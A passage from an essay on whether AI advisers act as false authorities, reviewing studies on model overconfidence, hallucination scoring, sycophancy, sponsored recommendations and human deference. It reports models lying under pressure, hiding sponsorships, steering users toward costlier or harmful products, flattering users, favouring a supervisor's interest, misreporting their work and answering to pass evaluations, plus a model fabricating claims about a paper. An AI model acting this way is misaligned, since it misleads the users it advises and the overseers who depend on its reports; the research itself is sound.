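These gaps are probably overstated, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for reasons such as an unexpected date format. With the whole folder, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers, a share that falls to about half under a provisional correction. Sánchez concludes that confident wrong answers remain common under every scoring method he tried. Both models now have newer versions, so the figures apply to mid-2026.

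He also found that the models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the corrected version, where zero would mean that their mistakes were unrelated. A second chatbot's agreement with the first is therefore some evidence that the answer is right, but weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

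### Predicting success before trying

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate the probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model then worked on the other 87 for up to three weeks.

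The model solved nine of the 87 research problems, with proofs that a computer checked. Nobody had solved these problems before, so this is impressive evidence of competence. But the model had given itself an average chance of 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, and it solved 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, and answering "10%" would have scored about 0.09.

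Its estimates were still informative. A solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with those the model rated highest and ignore the percentages themselves. Foster and Hart had this kind of forecaster in mind, one whose record others can use after correcting it.

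The design exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat. Even if a model's estimates were too high as often as too low, the problems it rated highest would mostly be ones it had overrated, so it would do worse on them than it expected. Researchers choosing their own projects face the same problem, and Khaitan and colleagues remark that human mathematicians often spend years on problems they never solve. Even so, a gap between 62% and 10% is too big to attribute to selection alone without evidence that the model does much better on problems someone else has chosen.

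Other models show the same pattern on other tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested overestimated how likely it was to succeed, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

Barkan and colleagues also let the models decide whether to take on tasks where failure was penalised. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of their chances of success, but the choices turned out badly because those estimates were too high. This is the finding that looks most like quackery, because a quack, unlike a charlatan, trusts his own remedy enough to take it when he falls ill. If the models had been exaggerating for an audience, we would expect them to turn down bets that their stated confidence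 made attractive, but they mostly accepted them. This isn't conclusive, since a model could also have more or less made up an estimate and then made choices to fit it.

### Does a model know itself, or only its kind?

A quack has a view of his own abilities, but when a language model describes its abilities, it may only be describing AI systems in general, as someone might answer a question about his driving by thinking about the average driver.

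Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models showed nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in when a user pushes back and lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The models did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The models gave a general theory of AI assistants, with a bias in their own favour.

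*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results from earlier work. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, and took this as a sign of privileged access. Song and colleagues replied that models are good at predicting any model similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself.

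An accurate warning is about as useful to a client whether it comes from introspection or from general knowledge. A doctor doesn't need to introspect to give the useful warning that "people in my line of work tend to miss this disease". But general knowledge of how AI models fail won't reveal a weakness peculiar to one model, such as having learned to recognise dangerous moles by the rulers next to them in photographs. Developers have to find those weaknesses by testing.

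### Knowing when not to answer

Declining to answer is another way for an adviser to show that it knows its limits. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a test that asks a model whether it has the knowledge to answer a question, and separately asks the question itself. The model's self-assessment counts as accurate if it answered "yes" and then got the question right, or answered "no" and then failed.

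A model can score high on this test without knowing which questions it will get wrong. If it can answer 90% of the questions, it will score 90% by always saying "yes". As with Ben and Ada, the test is more informative when the tester looks separately at the cases where the model said "no".

Models can learn to decline to answer quite often. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a benchmark of factual questions run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). This was the lowest rate among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. On questions this hard, a model can keep its rate that low only by often admitting that it doesn't know.

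In Sánchez's test, by contrast, no model declined to answer any question. But the models were instructed to answer every question and got no credit for declining.

### Why guessing pays

That last detail is central to the best-known explanation of why models make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on an exam when unsure. They argue that some errors arise in the first stage of training because the model can't tell certain false statements from true ones. These errors persist because developers train models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing.

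Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering and none from declining, so it should answer however small *p* is. Now suppose a wrong answer loses three points. Answering then earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 4*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. If the penalty is *c* points, the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*c* + 1). For a question about something like a drug dose, a penalty of 99 points would mean that the model should answer only if it was more than 99% sure.

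Suppose two models take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both know the answers to 60 and would have to guess at random on the other 40. One model guesses on all 40, and the other declines to answer them.

| Scoring | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 60 + 10 = 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points | 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 | 60 |

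Under the first rule the guesser looks like the better model, although both models have the same knowledge and only the guesser gave the user 30 false answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), many of the most widely cited tests of language models use this rule, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing tests are scored. They think adding a few more hallucination tests would not help much while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

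A penalty for failed attempts works only if the model estimates its chances accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra rated 17 of the open conjectures at 75% or more. If a success had earned one point and a failure had lost three, those estimates would have justified trying all 17. It solved four, so it would have scored 4 − 39 = −35, while a model that declined everything would have scored zero. Training on scores like this might teach a model to lower its estimates, but announcing the penalty to an overconfident model would not.

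Other explanations may also be partly right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a mathematical argument by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. But clients can do without an answer to every question, as long as the model admits when it doesn't have one.

One explanation in the same paper is that people who rate a model's answers prefer the ones that agree with them, so training on these ratings can reward agreement rather than truth. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. The models they used are long out of date, but Sánchez's results show that newer ones still state high confidence in many wrong answers. He didn't measure whether anybody believed those answers.

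A model that guesses because its training rewarded guessing doesn't fit either of Jäger's types very well. A student who guesses in an exam is neither a quack nor a charlatan, because she isn't advising anyone and the examiner knows that students guess. The problem arises when a model with the same habit answers a patient, who takes the guess as advice. The developer doesn't have the student's excuse, because the developer knows that a model trained like an exam-taker will be used for advice, and can change the scoring.

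### Mistakes and lies

All of these tests compare a model's answers with the truth, so they can't distinguish a model that is wrong from one that gives an answer it has grounds to think is false. Richard Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to separate the two. They ask a model a question neutrally, then put it in a situation with some pressure to give a particular answer, and compare its responses.

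Suppose the makers of Dr Vera's app instruct the model to protect sales, and a customer asks whether the app works on dark skin, which it doesn't.

| Asked neutrally | Asked by the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It doesn't work" | "It doesn't work" | Accurate and honest |
| "It works" | "It works" | Mistaken but honest |
| "It doesn't work" | "It works" | A lie |
| "It works" | "It doesn't work" | A lie that happens to be true |

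The second and third models would score the same on a test of accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but not more honest.

The method treats a model's neutral answer as its belief, which philosophers who deny that models have beliefs will not accept. But the method only requires that the neutral answer is stable and that the pressure is what changes it. Humanity's First Exam shows why testers have to check this. If a model's answers vary when only the wording changes, a difference between its neutral answer and its answer under pressure may be due to ordinary unreliability.

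The lying model in the third row knows the answer, in whatever sense a model can know anything, but tells the customer something else. This makes it a non-performer rather than a charlatan, since Jäger's charlatans are incompetent. It is closer to Nassar than to Cagliostro, although the pressure to lie comes from the company's instructions and the model may have nothing to gain.

A tester looking for something like a charlatan would have to ask a model about its competence instead of the subject itself. She could ask neutrally how likely its judgment of a mole is to be right, then compare that figure with its answer to a worried customer. If the neutral answer is consistently 55% and the answer to the customer is consistently "I'm certain", the model is misleading the customer about its ability. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that she should also check the neutral figure against the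 model's record, because its description of itself may be generic and flattering.

An AI adviser's confession is poor evidence of whether it knew it was wrong. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez with his paper, it gave him accurate tables from his results and three unsupported claims about the paper's design, all in the same confident tone. When he checked the documents and challenged it, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This doesn't show that the model had known all along, although it would sound like such an admission from a person. Sánchez had already found the errors, and a model that had simply been wrong could have written the same sentence because it suited the conversation.

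## Can a competent AI adviser betray its user?

Nassar was competent to help his patients but failed Jäger's performance condition, because he used his skill and their trust against them. An AI adviser fails in the same way if it can give its user a good answer but gives a worse one. It might do this because the company running it profits from the worse answer, because the user prefers that answer, or because the model has developed an aim of its own. Experiments show that models will flatter users and steer them towards sponsors, but there is much less evidence about models having aims of their own.

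### When someone pays for the recommendation

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries, but The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of countries at 83.

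OpenAI promises that ads in ChatGPT "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are labelled and appear apart from the answer. The company picks them by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages, and that advertisers compete in an auction. During the test, OpenAI kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics.

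Google is putting ads closer to the advice. In AI Mode, its conversational search service, it has been testing "Highlighted Answers", ads placed inside a list of recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) also describes ads in which its Gemini model explains the product, and calls these explanations "independent". They may be independent of the advertiser, but they come from Google, which the advertiser is paying. Both formats carry a "Sponsored" label. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. According to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026), a Google DeepMind job advertisement suggests that ads based on users' conversations will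 come to the Gemini app too. Google's documentation, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries*, excludes finance, healthcare and politics from ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

Anthropic has decided not to show ads in Claude, though it has not ruled out revisiting the decision. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one funded by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has revenue targets.

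### Do models steer, and do people notice?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site asked the model, in instructions that a user wouldn't see, to favour certain airlines, but left it free not to. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

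| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. When they brought up a sponsored alternative, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested.

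Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with two of the same models and ten open-weight models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models could evidently compare two flights, so incompetence does not explain the bad recommendations. An earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), similarly found that telling a model to work ads into its answers lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

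A table helps less when the product itself is harmful. Maier and colleagues had users describe money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders. The ten models did so in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even a warning against one. They checked 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2%, but with so small a sample, it could be as high as about 10%. Even at 10%, the great majority of the replies would be promotions.

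Those experiments had no real customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. The last column below shows how accurately people identified the promoted books afterwards; anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

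| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

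The labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The model's own sales talk changed people's choices, but merely listing sponsored books first in the chat did not work significantly better than listing them first in a search engine.

If OpenAI's ads don't change ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI promises, the experiment gives little reason to think that the ads corrupt ChatGPT's advice. Google's Highlighted Answers are harder to judge because they combine a place in the list with model-written text about the product. Users can't check OpenAI's promise by reading their own chats, but researchers could by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after that company starts to advertise.

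The e-book study also can't show that buyers ended up worse off, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average. When the researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The flights are a clearer case of harm, because the user would have paid nearly twice the price for much the same journey.

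If an assistant steers people like this, the predator is the company that told it to, and the model is mostly an instrument, like a butcher's rigged scale. Unlike a scale, a model can refuse, and models given the same request complied at rates from 28% to 83%. The developer's training probably accounts for much of that difference, so a developer may share the blame with the company that wrote the instructions. In Jäger's terms, a company that presents its assistant as the customer's adviser while having it push overpriced flights is a witting non-performer.

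### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) lists several forms that earlier researchers have measured. Models agree with a user's stated opinions, give up correct answers under pressure, and praise a text more when the user claims to have written it.

Training on people's approval can produce this without anyone intending it. Developers typically show raters two answers to the same message and ask which is better. They then train a second model to give every answer a score *r*, chosen so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

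1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Finally, they adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. Truth affects the scores only through the raters' preferences.

Suppose that raters who think antibiotics cure colds choose the answer that agrees with them in 70% of comparisons, and that all other raters choose the correct answer in 90%. If a fifth of raters hold the mistaken view, the correct answer to "Do antibiotics cure colds?" will win 78% of comparisons. Now suppose the message is "I'm taking antibiotics, so my cold should be gone soon", and the raters are people who write such messages. Nearly all of them hold the mistaken view, so the answer that agrees with them will win about 70% of comparisons. A model trained on both messages learns to answer the neutral question correctly but to confirm the mistake when the user already believes it.

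A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees is not always being sycophantic, because the user's opinion can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises this possibility in its title. But the evidence is usually weak. If a model that is right 90% of the time hears disagreement from a user who is right 60% of the time, it should become slightly less confident but keep its answer. It is not updating sensibly if it changes its answer just because the user sounds sure.

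A sycophantic adviser can also mislead people when everything it tells them is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence people see. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule about the numbers from 1 to 100. The rule is "even numbers", but she suspects "multiples of four". A sycophantic assistant gives her examples that fit her guess, such as 8, 20 and 64, which also fit the real rule. If she assumes the examples were chosen at random, each one doubles the odds in favour of her guess, because there are half as many multiples of four as even numbers. Five examples multiply those odds by 32. If the five had been chosen at random from the even numbers, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one proved her wrong.

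The researchers tested this with people who had to discover a number rule. An ordinary GPT model had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In both cases, fewer people found the rule than when they saw random examples of it, and people became too confident. A test for lying, such as Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, would miss this kind of failure because the assistant says nothing false.

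### How much harm does flattery do?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. The model in that experiment was measurably sycophantic, yet people who consulted it became more accurate on average on questions with a right answer. Their choices also moved closer together, although one might expect flattery to push people with different opinions further apart. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence.

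These results don't rule out real damage from sycophancy. Suppose the client who is right 60% of the time always says what she thinks first, then accepts the answer of the authority who is right 90% of the time. A sycophantic authority gives in to her in half of their disagreements.

| | Honest adviser | Adviser who gives in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Client's final answers that are right | 90% | 75% |
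| Chance she is right when the adviser agrees with her | 93% | 72% |
| Chance the adviser is right when it disagrees with her | 86% | 86% |

The sycophantic adviser still raises her score from 60% to 75%, so an experiment that compared it with no adviser would find a benefit. But she gets 15 fewer answers right in every 100 than she would with an honest adviser. The sycophantic adviser's agreement is also much less informative than the honest one's, though its disagreement is just as informative. People who suspect a chatbot of flattery therefore have more reason to listen when it contradicts them than when it agrees.

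People seem to like the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more trust in a sycophantic model's ability and integrity, and were more willing to use it again. This gives any company that wants returning customers a reason to tolerate sycophancy, whether it makes money from ads or, like Anthropic, from subscriptions and business contracts. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little evidence that users' choices push the market towards more harmful sycophancy, so it is unclear how strong this incentive is in practice.

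There may be no predator behind a sycophantic AI adviser. A manufacturer of bathroom scales that keeps whichever design gets the best reviews might end up with one that reads two kilos low, without intending to deceive anyone. At first the manufacturer is an unwitting non-performer, but if it checks the scale against a better one, finds the error and keeps selling it, it becomes a witting one. A developer that has measured its model's sycophancy is in much the same position.

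The model is harder to classify. It resembles a witting non-performer if it still treats the correct answer as correct while endorsing the user's mistake, and an unwitting one if the user's opinion changes whatever in the model works like a belief. Its correct answer to a neutral question doesn't settle this, because it gave that answer before reading the user's opinion. A tester could check by letting the model endorse the mistake and then asking it, in the same conversation, to mark an exam paper containing the same claim.

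An AI adviser can also fail one person by pleasing another. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. When a model reported to a supervisor who had a personal stake in the decision, such as a bonus, its recommendations shifted towards the supervisor's interest at the company's expense. It had not been told to do this, and it often presented the result as objective business advice. A colleague who relied on that advice would be trusting a false authority on the investment, and even the supervisor might not know the advice was biased.

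### Could a model have aims of its own?

In tests, models have sometimes deceived people by misreporting what they did, misstating their reasons for an answer, or giving developers answers that would get the model through an evaluation. This matters for advice because users often have only the model's account of how it reached a conclusion.

But deception alone doesn't show whose aim it serves. In Ren and colleagues' tests, for example, the pressure to lie came from the situation the researchers had set up. *Loyalty Capture* shows that biased advice can arise without instructions, but the bias favoured the supervisor, not the model. A bias would be better evidence of a model's own aim if it benefited no person and stayed the same whoever ran the model and whoever asked. For example, a model might consistently exaggerate the risks of consulting anyone else, even though its developers had not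 rewarded this.

If researchers found such a bias, the best candidate for the predator would be the model itself, not someone using it as an instrument, because it would be working against both its users and its makers. It would be a witting non-performer if it concealed an answer that it otherwise treated as correct. Removing the advertisers or changing the instructions would not help. Anthropic gives a related reason for caution in its post on advertising, saying that its understanding of how models translate goals into behaviour "is still developing".

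### Can something without goodwill betray anyone?

Some philosophers would reject the question because they think trust, unlike reliance, involves expecting goodwill. Löschke (2025) accepts in *Credible LLMs* that AI systems don't care about anything and so can't be trustworthy in this sense. If only someone who can be trusted can betray, a chatbot can disappoint its users but can't betray them.

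That seems right about the word "betray", unless models turn out to have aims and attitudes of the relevant kind. The performance condition still applies, because it requires reliability, not goodwill. An assistant that can identify the cheaper flight but recommends the more expensive one fails this condition, even if it bears no one ill will. It is a false authority for its users, and people may also have really betrayed them. For example, OpenAI has told users that ads don't affect its answers. If OpenAI broke that promise, users could reasonably feel betrayed by it.

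Löschke suggests that designers should aim for credibility, which in a human expert means being knowledgeable and truthful. For a language model, he turns truthfulness into three rules. The model should not nudge people towards a particular action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise it lacks. A designer can test for all three without asking whether the model means well. He also thinks users should weigh an AI system's advice along with their other reasons, even if preemption is right for human experts, because otherwise people would lose meaningful control. The table gives another reason to weigh the advice, since a client who lets a sycophant's word replace her own reasons may only be getting her own opinion back.

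### Duties of loyalty

The law treats human advisers differently from salespeople. A lawyer normally can't act for two clients whose interests conflict unless both give informed consent, and a trustee can't profit from a trust without permission. A car dealer mustn't deceive customers but owes them no such loyalty. AI assistants don't fit clearly into either category, because they talk like advisers but the companies behind them may earn money from sales, as a dealer does.

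American consumer law protects users at least as well as it protects a dealer's customers. Wu and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking that looks objective as deceptive if payments secretly determine the order. Hiding a sponsorship or a price could break the same rules. But these rules rely heavily on disclosure, and in an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the people who were warned and saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

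A duty of loyalty would go further and forbid some recommendations even when they are honestly labelled. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that online companies owe such duties to the people whose data they hold, as "information fiduciaries", and one could extend this to companies that offer AI advice. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that these companies' directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the advertising. A law could settle that conflict by putting users first, but it would threaten the income that pays for free access. OpenAI gives free access as its main reason for showing ads.

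Engineers have begun training AI agents to protect the interests of the person they act for, as *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes. One of the paper's prompts lists things for the model to consider: which information from others may be an attempt to influence it, what it should keep private, and what would best serve the user's long-term interests. The mention of long-term interests matters because a model trained only to give users the answers they want to hear would be sycophantic.

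Any law or contract that imposes such a duty also has to specify the client to whom the adviser owes it. The models in *Loyalty Capture* were loyal to the supervisor rather than to the company that needed sound advice. Once the client is specified, an auditor could test for loyalty much as Wu and colleagues did, by asking for the same advice many times and changing only who stands to gain from it.

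## Do people defer to AI advisers more than they should?

A disloyal or flattering adviser does harm only if people follow it. But following an adviser isn't a mistake just because the advice turns out to be wrong. A client who is right 60% of the time should follow an adviser who is right 90% of the time, even though the client will sometimes be wrong as a result. To say that people defer too much, we need a standard that doesn't depend on how each answer turned out.

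Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines "AI preemptionism", the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since some specialised systems are more accurate than doctors and don't get tired. But he thinks the familiar objections to preemption are stronger for AI. People who know that a system has an excellent record may assume that it has already taken into account everything they know. A human expert may hesitate when a question is beyond her expertise, while a system's wrong answer can look just like its right ones. An expert can also usually explain her view, whereas many systems return only a verdict, so a user who gives up her own reasons doesn't get new ones.

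That last objection applies more to a program that classifies X-rays than to a chatbot. A chatbot will give reasons for almost anything, but those reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

Lange's rule is to defer by default to a system that has earned authority, but to hold back in four situations. Suppose the makers of Dr Vera's app had tested it properly on photographs of moles. A user should still hold back if she asks about her lease, because they didn't test the app on that kind of question. She should also hold back if the app keeps making mistakes, if a comparably reliable dermatologist or AI system disagrees with it, or if she knows something it probably didn't take into account, such as that the mole bled last week.

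Lange's view is closer to preemption than he suggests. Grundmann also lets clients use evidence that an expert has missed or that falls outside the expert's field. And when none of Lange's exceptions applies, the user defers. Lange's main addition is that the user must keep watching for the exceptions. He thinks this would help stop doctors who use AI from losing their skills, and that it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't rest on ethics.

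Lange accepts that few current systems qualify for default deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its area, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some closely tested medical imaging systems come close to meeting these conditions. A general chatbot answers questions about anything and has no defined area in which its accuracy has been tested, so on a strict reading of these conditions nobody should defer to one by default.

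That standard seems too strict for someone who can't reach a doctor and whose chatbot is right more often than she is. Under a weaker standard, a user should defer if the adviser is more likely to be right than she is, given what she can tell. People can then go wrong by accepting bad advice when their own answer was better, or by rejecting good advice when their own was worse.

### Advisers that are always wrong

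In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust to an AI adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. One was whether a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and students in the first experiment got only 49% right, about what guessing would give.

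Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, with false claims if necessary. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants agreed with the adviser after that conversation.

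| Experiment and adviser | Did people learn the right answers? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the student had been very unsure about. Students who saw the right answer after each conversation trusted the bad adviser less than the good one, while those who didn't see it trusted both equally.

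In the third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser had a harder task. In the last conversation, it had to talk each student out of the correct answer they had given with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, the adviser that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

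The 67% shows that students had learned from the adviser's record, but also that someone can exploit a good record to mislead people. The reliable adviser was wrong in the last conversation, and students who had sensibly come to trust it gave up a correct answer.

### How much of this is too much?

Some of this deference was reasonable. A student who gets half the questions right, and never finds out that the adviser was wrong, loses little by switching to its answer. Even confident students had less reason to trust their own answers than they thought, because participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. A student who knew she was this overconfident, and had just seen the adviser get four out of four questions right, should have followed its advice.

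The 61% in the first experiment is harder to defend. When a question has only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the client can choose the other answer. A student who initially considers every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after four right answers, expect the next one to be right with a probability of 5/6, or 83%. After four wrong answers, the probability is 1/6, or 17%, so she should not follow the advice.

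Students who had the bad adviser rated its reliability at just 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its side. A high opinion of chatbots beforehand might have excused this. A student whose past experience amounted to nine right answers out of ten would still estimate the adviser's reliability at 9/14, or 64%, after four wrong ones. The low ratings suggest that these students didn't trust it that much. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since these students had been close to guessing, so the adviser's influence explains only part of the 61%.

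Students also seem to have rejected some false claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. In the third experiment, among students who got no feedback, the adviser persuaded the student in 81% of the early conversations where they disagreed and it was right, but in only 48% of those where they disagreed and it was wrong. Yet in the last conversation, students who had heard only false arguments were as easy to persuade as those who had heard only true ones.

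Students in the first experiment also could not tell why the bad adviser was wrong. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The second explanation was correct, since GPT-4.5 could answer the questions properly without those instructions. So even people who recognise a false authority may not know whether it is incompetent or is competent and misleading them.

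People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder. The AI was also more persuasive when it opened with flattery, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 adults recruited online. People sided with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time, counting conversations where the adviser agreed with them from the start. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, who often had to argue against their own answer, so the result doesn't show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor. The instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but nearly everyone who had the AI guessed that it was an AI. Those who had a person were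 about evenly split on whether it was a person or an AI.

A good record helped the AI far more than it helped the human advisers. One likely reason is that the human advisers often defended right answers with bad arguments. One adviser told a participant that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity".

The first three experiments used students at a single American university, who earned nothing for being right. Each person had only five short conversations in one sitting. Real chatbots aren't usually instructed to defend a wrong answer. But people who ask a chatbot about a diet or a career rarely learn within minutes whether it was right, so the conditions without feedback are probably more realistic in that respect.

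### Citations, confidence labels and visible reasoning

Developers could try to make up for missing feedback by giving users other signs of an answer's quality. Such a sign helps if it raises trust in good answers more than in bad ones.

Citations may fail this test even with doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares doctors' answers before and after they saw a model's answer. Doctors switched 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time (plausibly 51% to 78%) when they were right and the model was wrong. Results were very different when the doctor judged that a source supported the model's answer.

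| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doctor accepts correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Right doctor resists wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

If the sources caused these differences, they led 43 more of every 100 mistaken doctors to the right answer and 57 more of every 100 correct doctors to a wrong one. They would do more good than harm only if the model, rather than the doctor, was right in more than 57% of such disagreements. But the doctors decided for themselves which sources were supportive, and those who already found an answer plausible may have been more likely to judge its sources supportive.

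In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested signs of confidence on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount.

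People rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the incorrect ones 3.63. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did. That would be useful if the labels were accurate, but wrong answers marked as high confidence would get extra trust.

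Users may also misunderstand what a model's confidence percentage means. In interviews with eight users, some took it to be the chance that the answer was correct, as a forecaster would. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was correct, or how closely the answer matched its source. Even a perfectly calibrated model could mislead someone who thinks "85%" means that 15% of the text is wrong.

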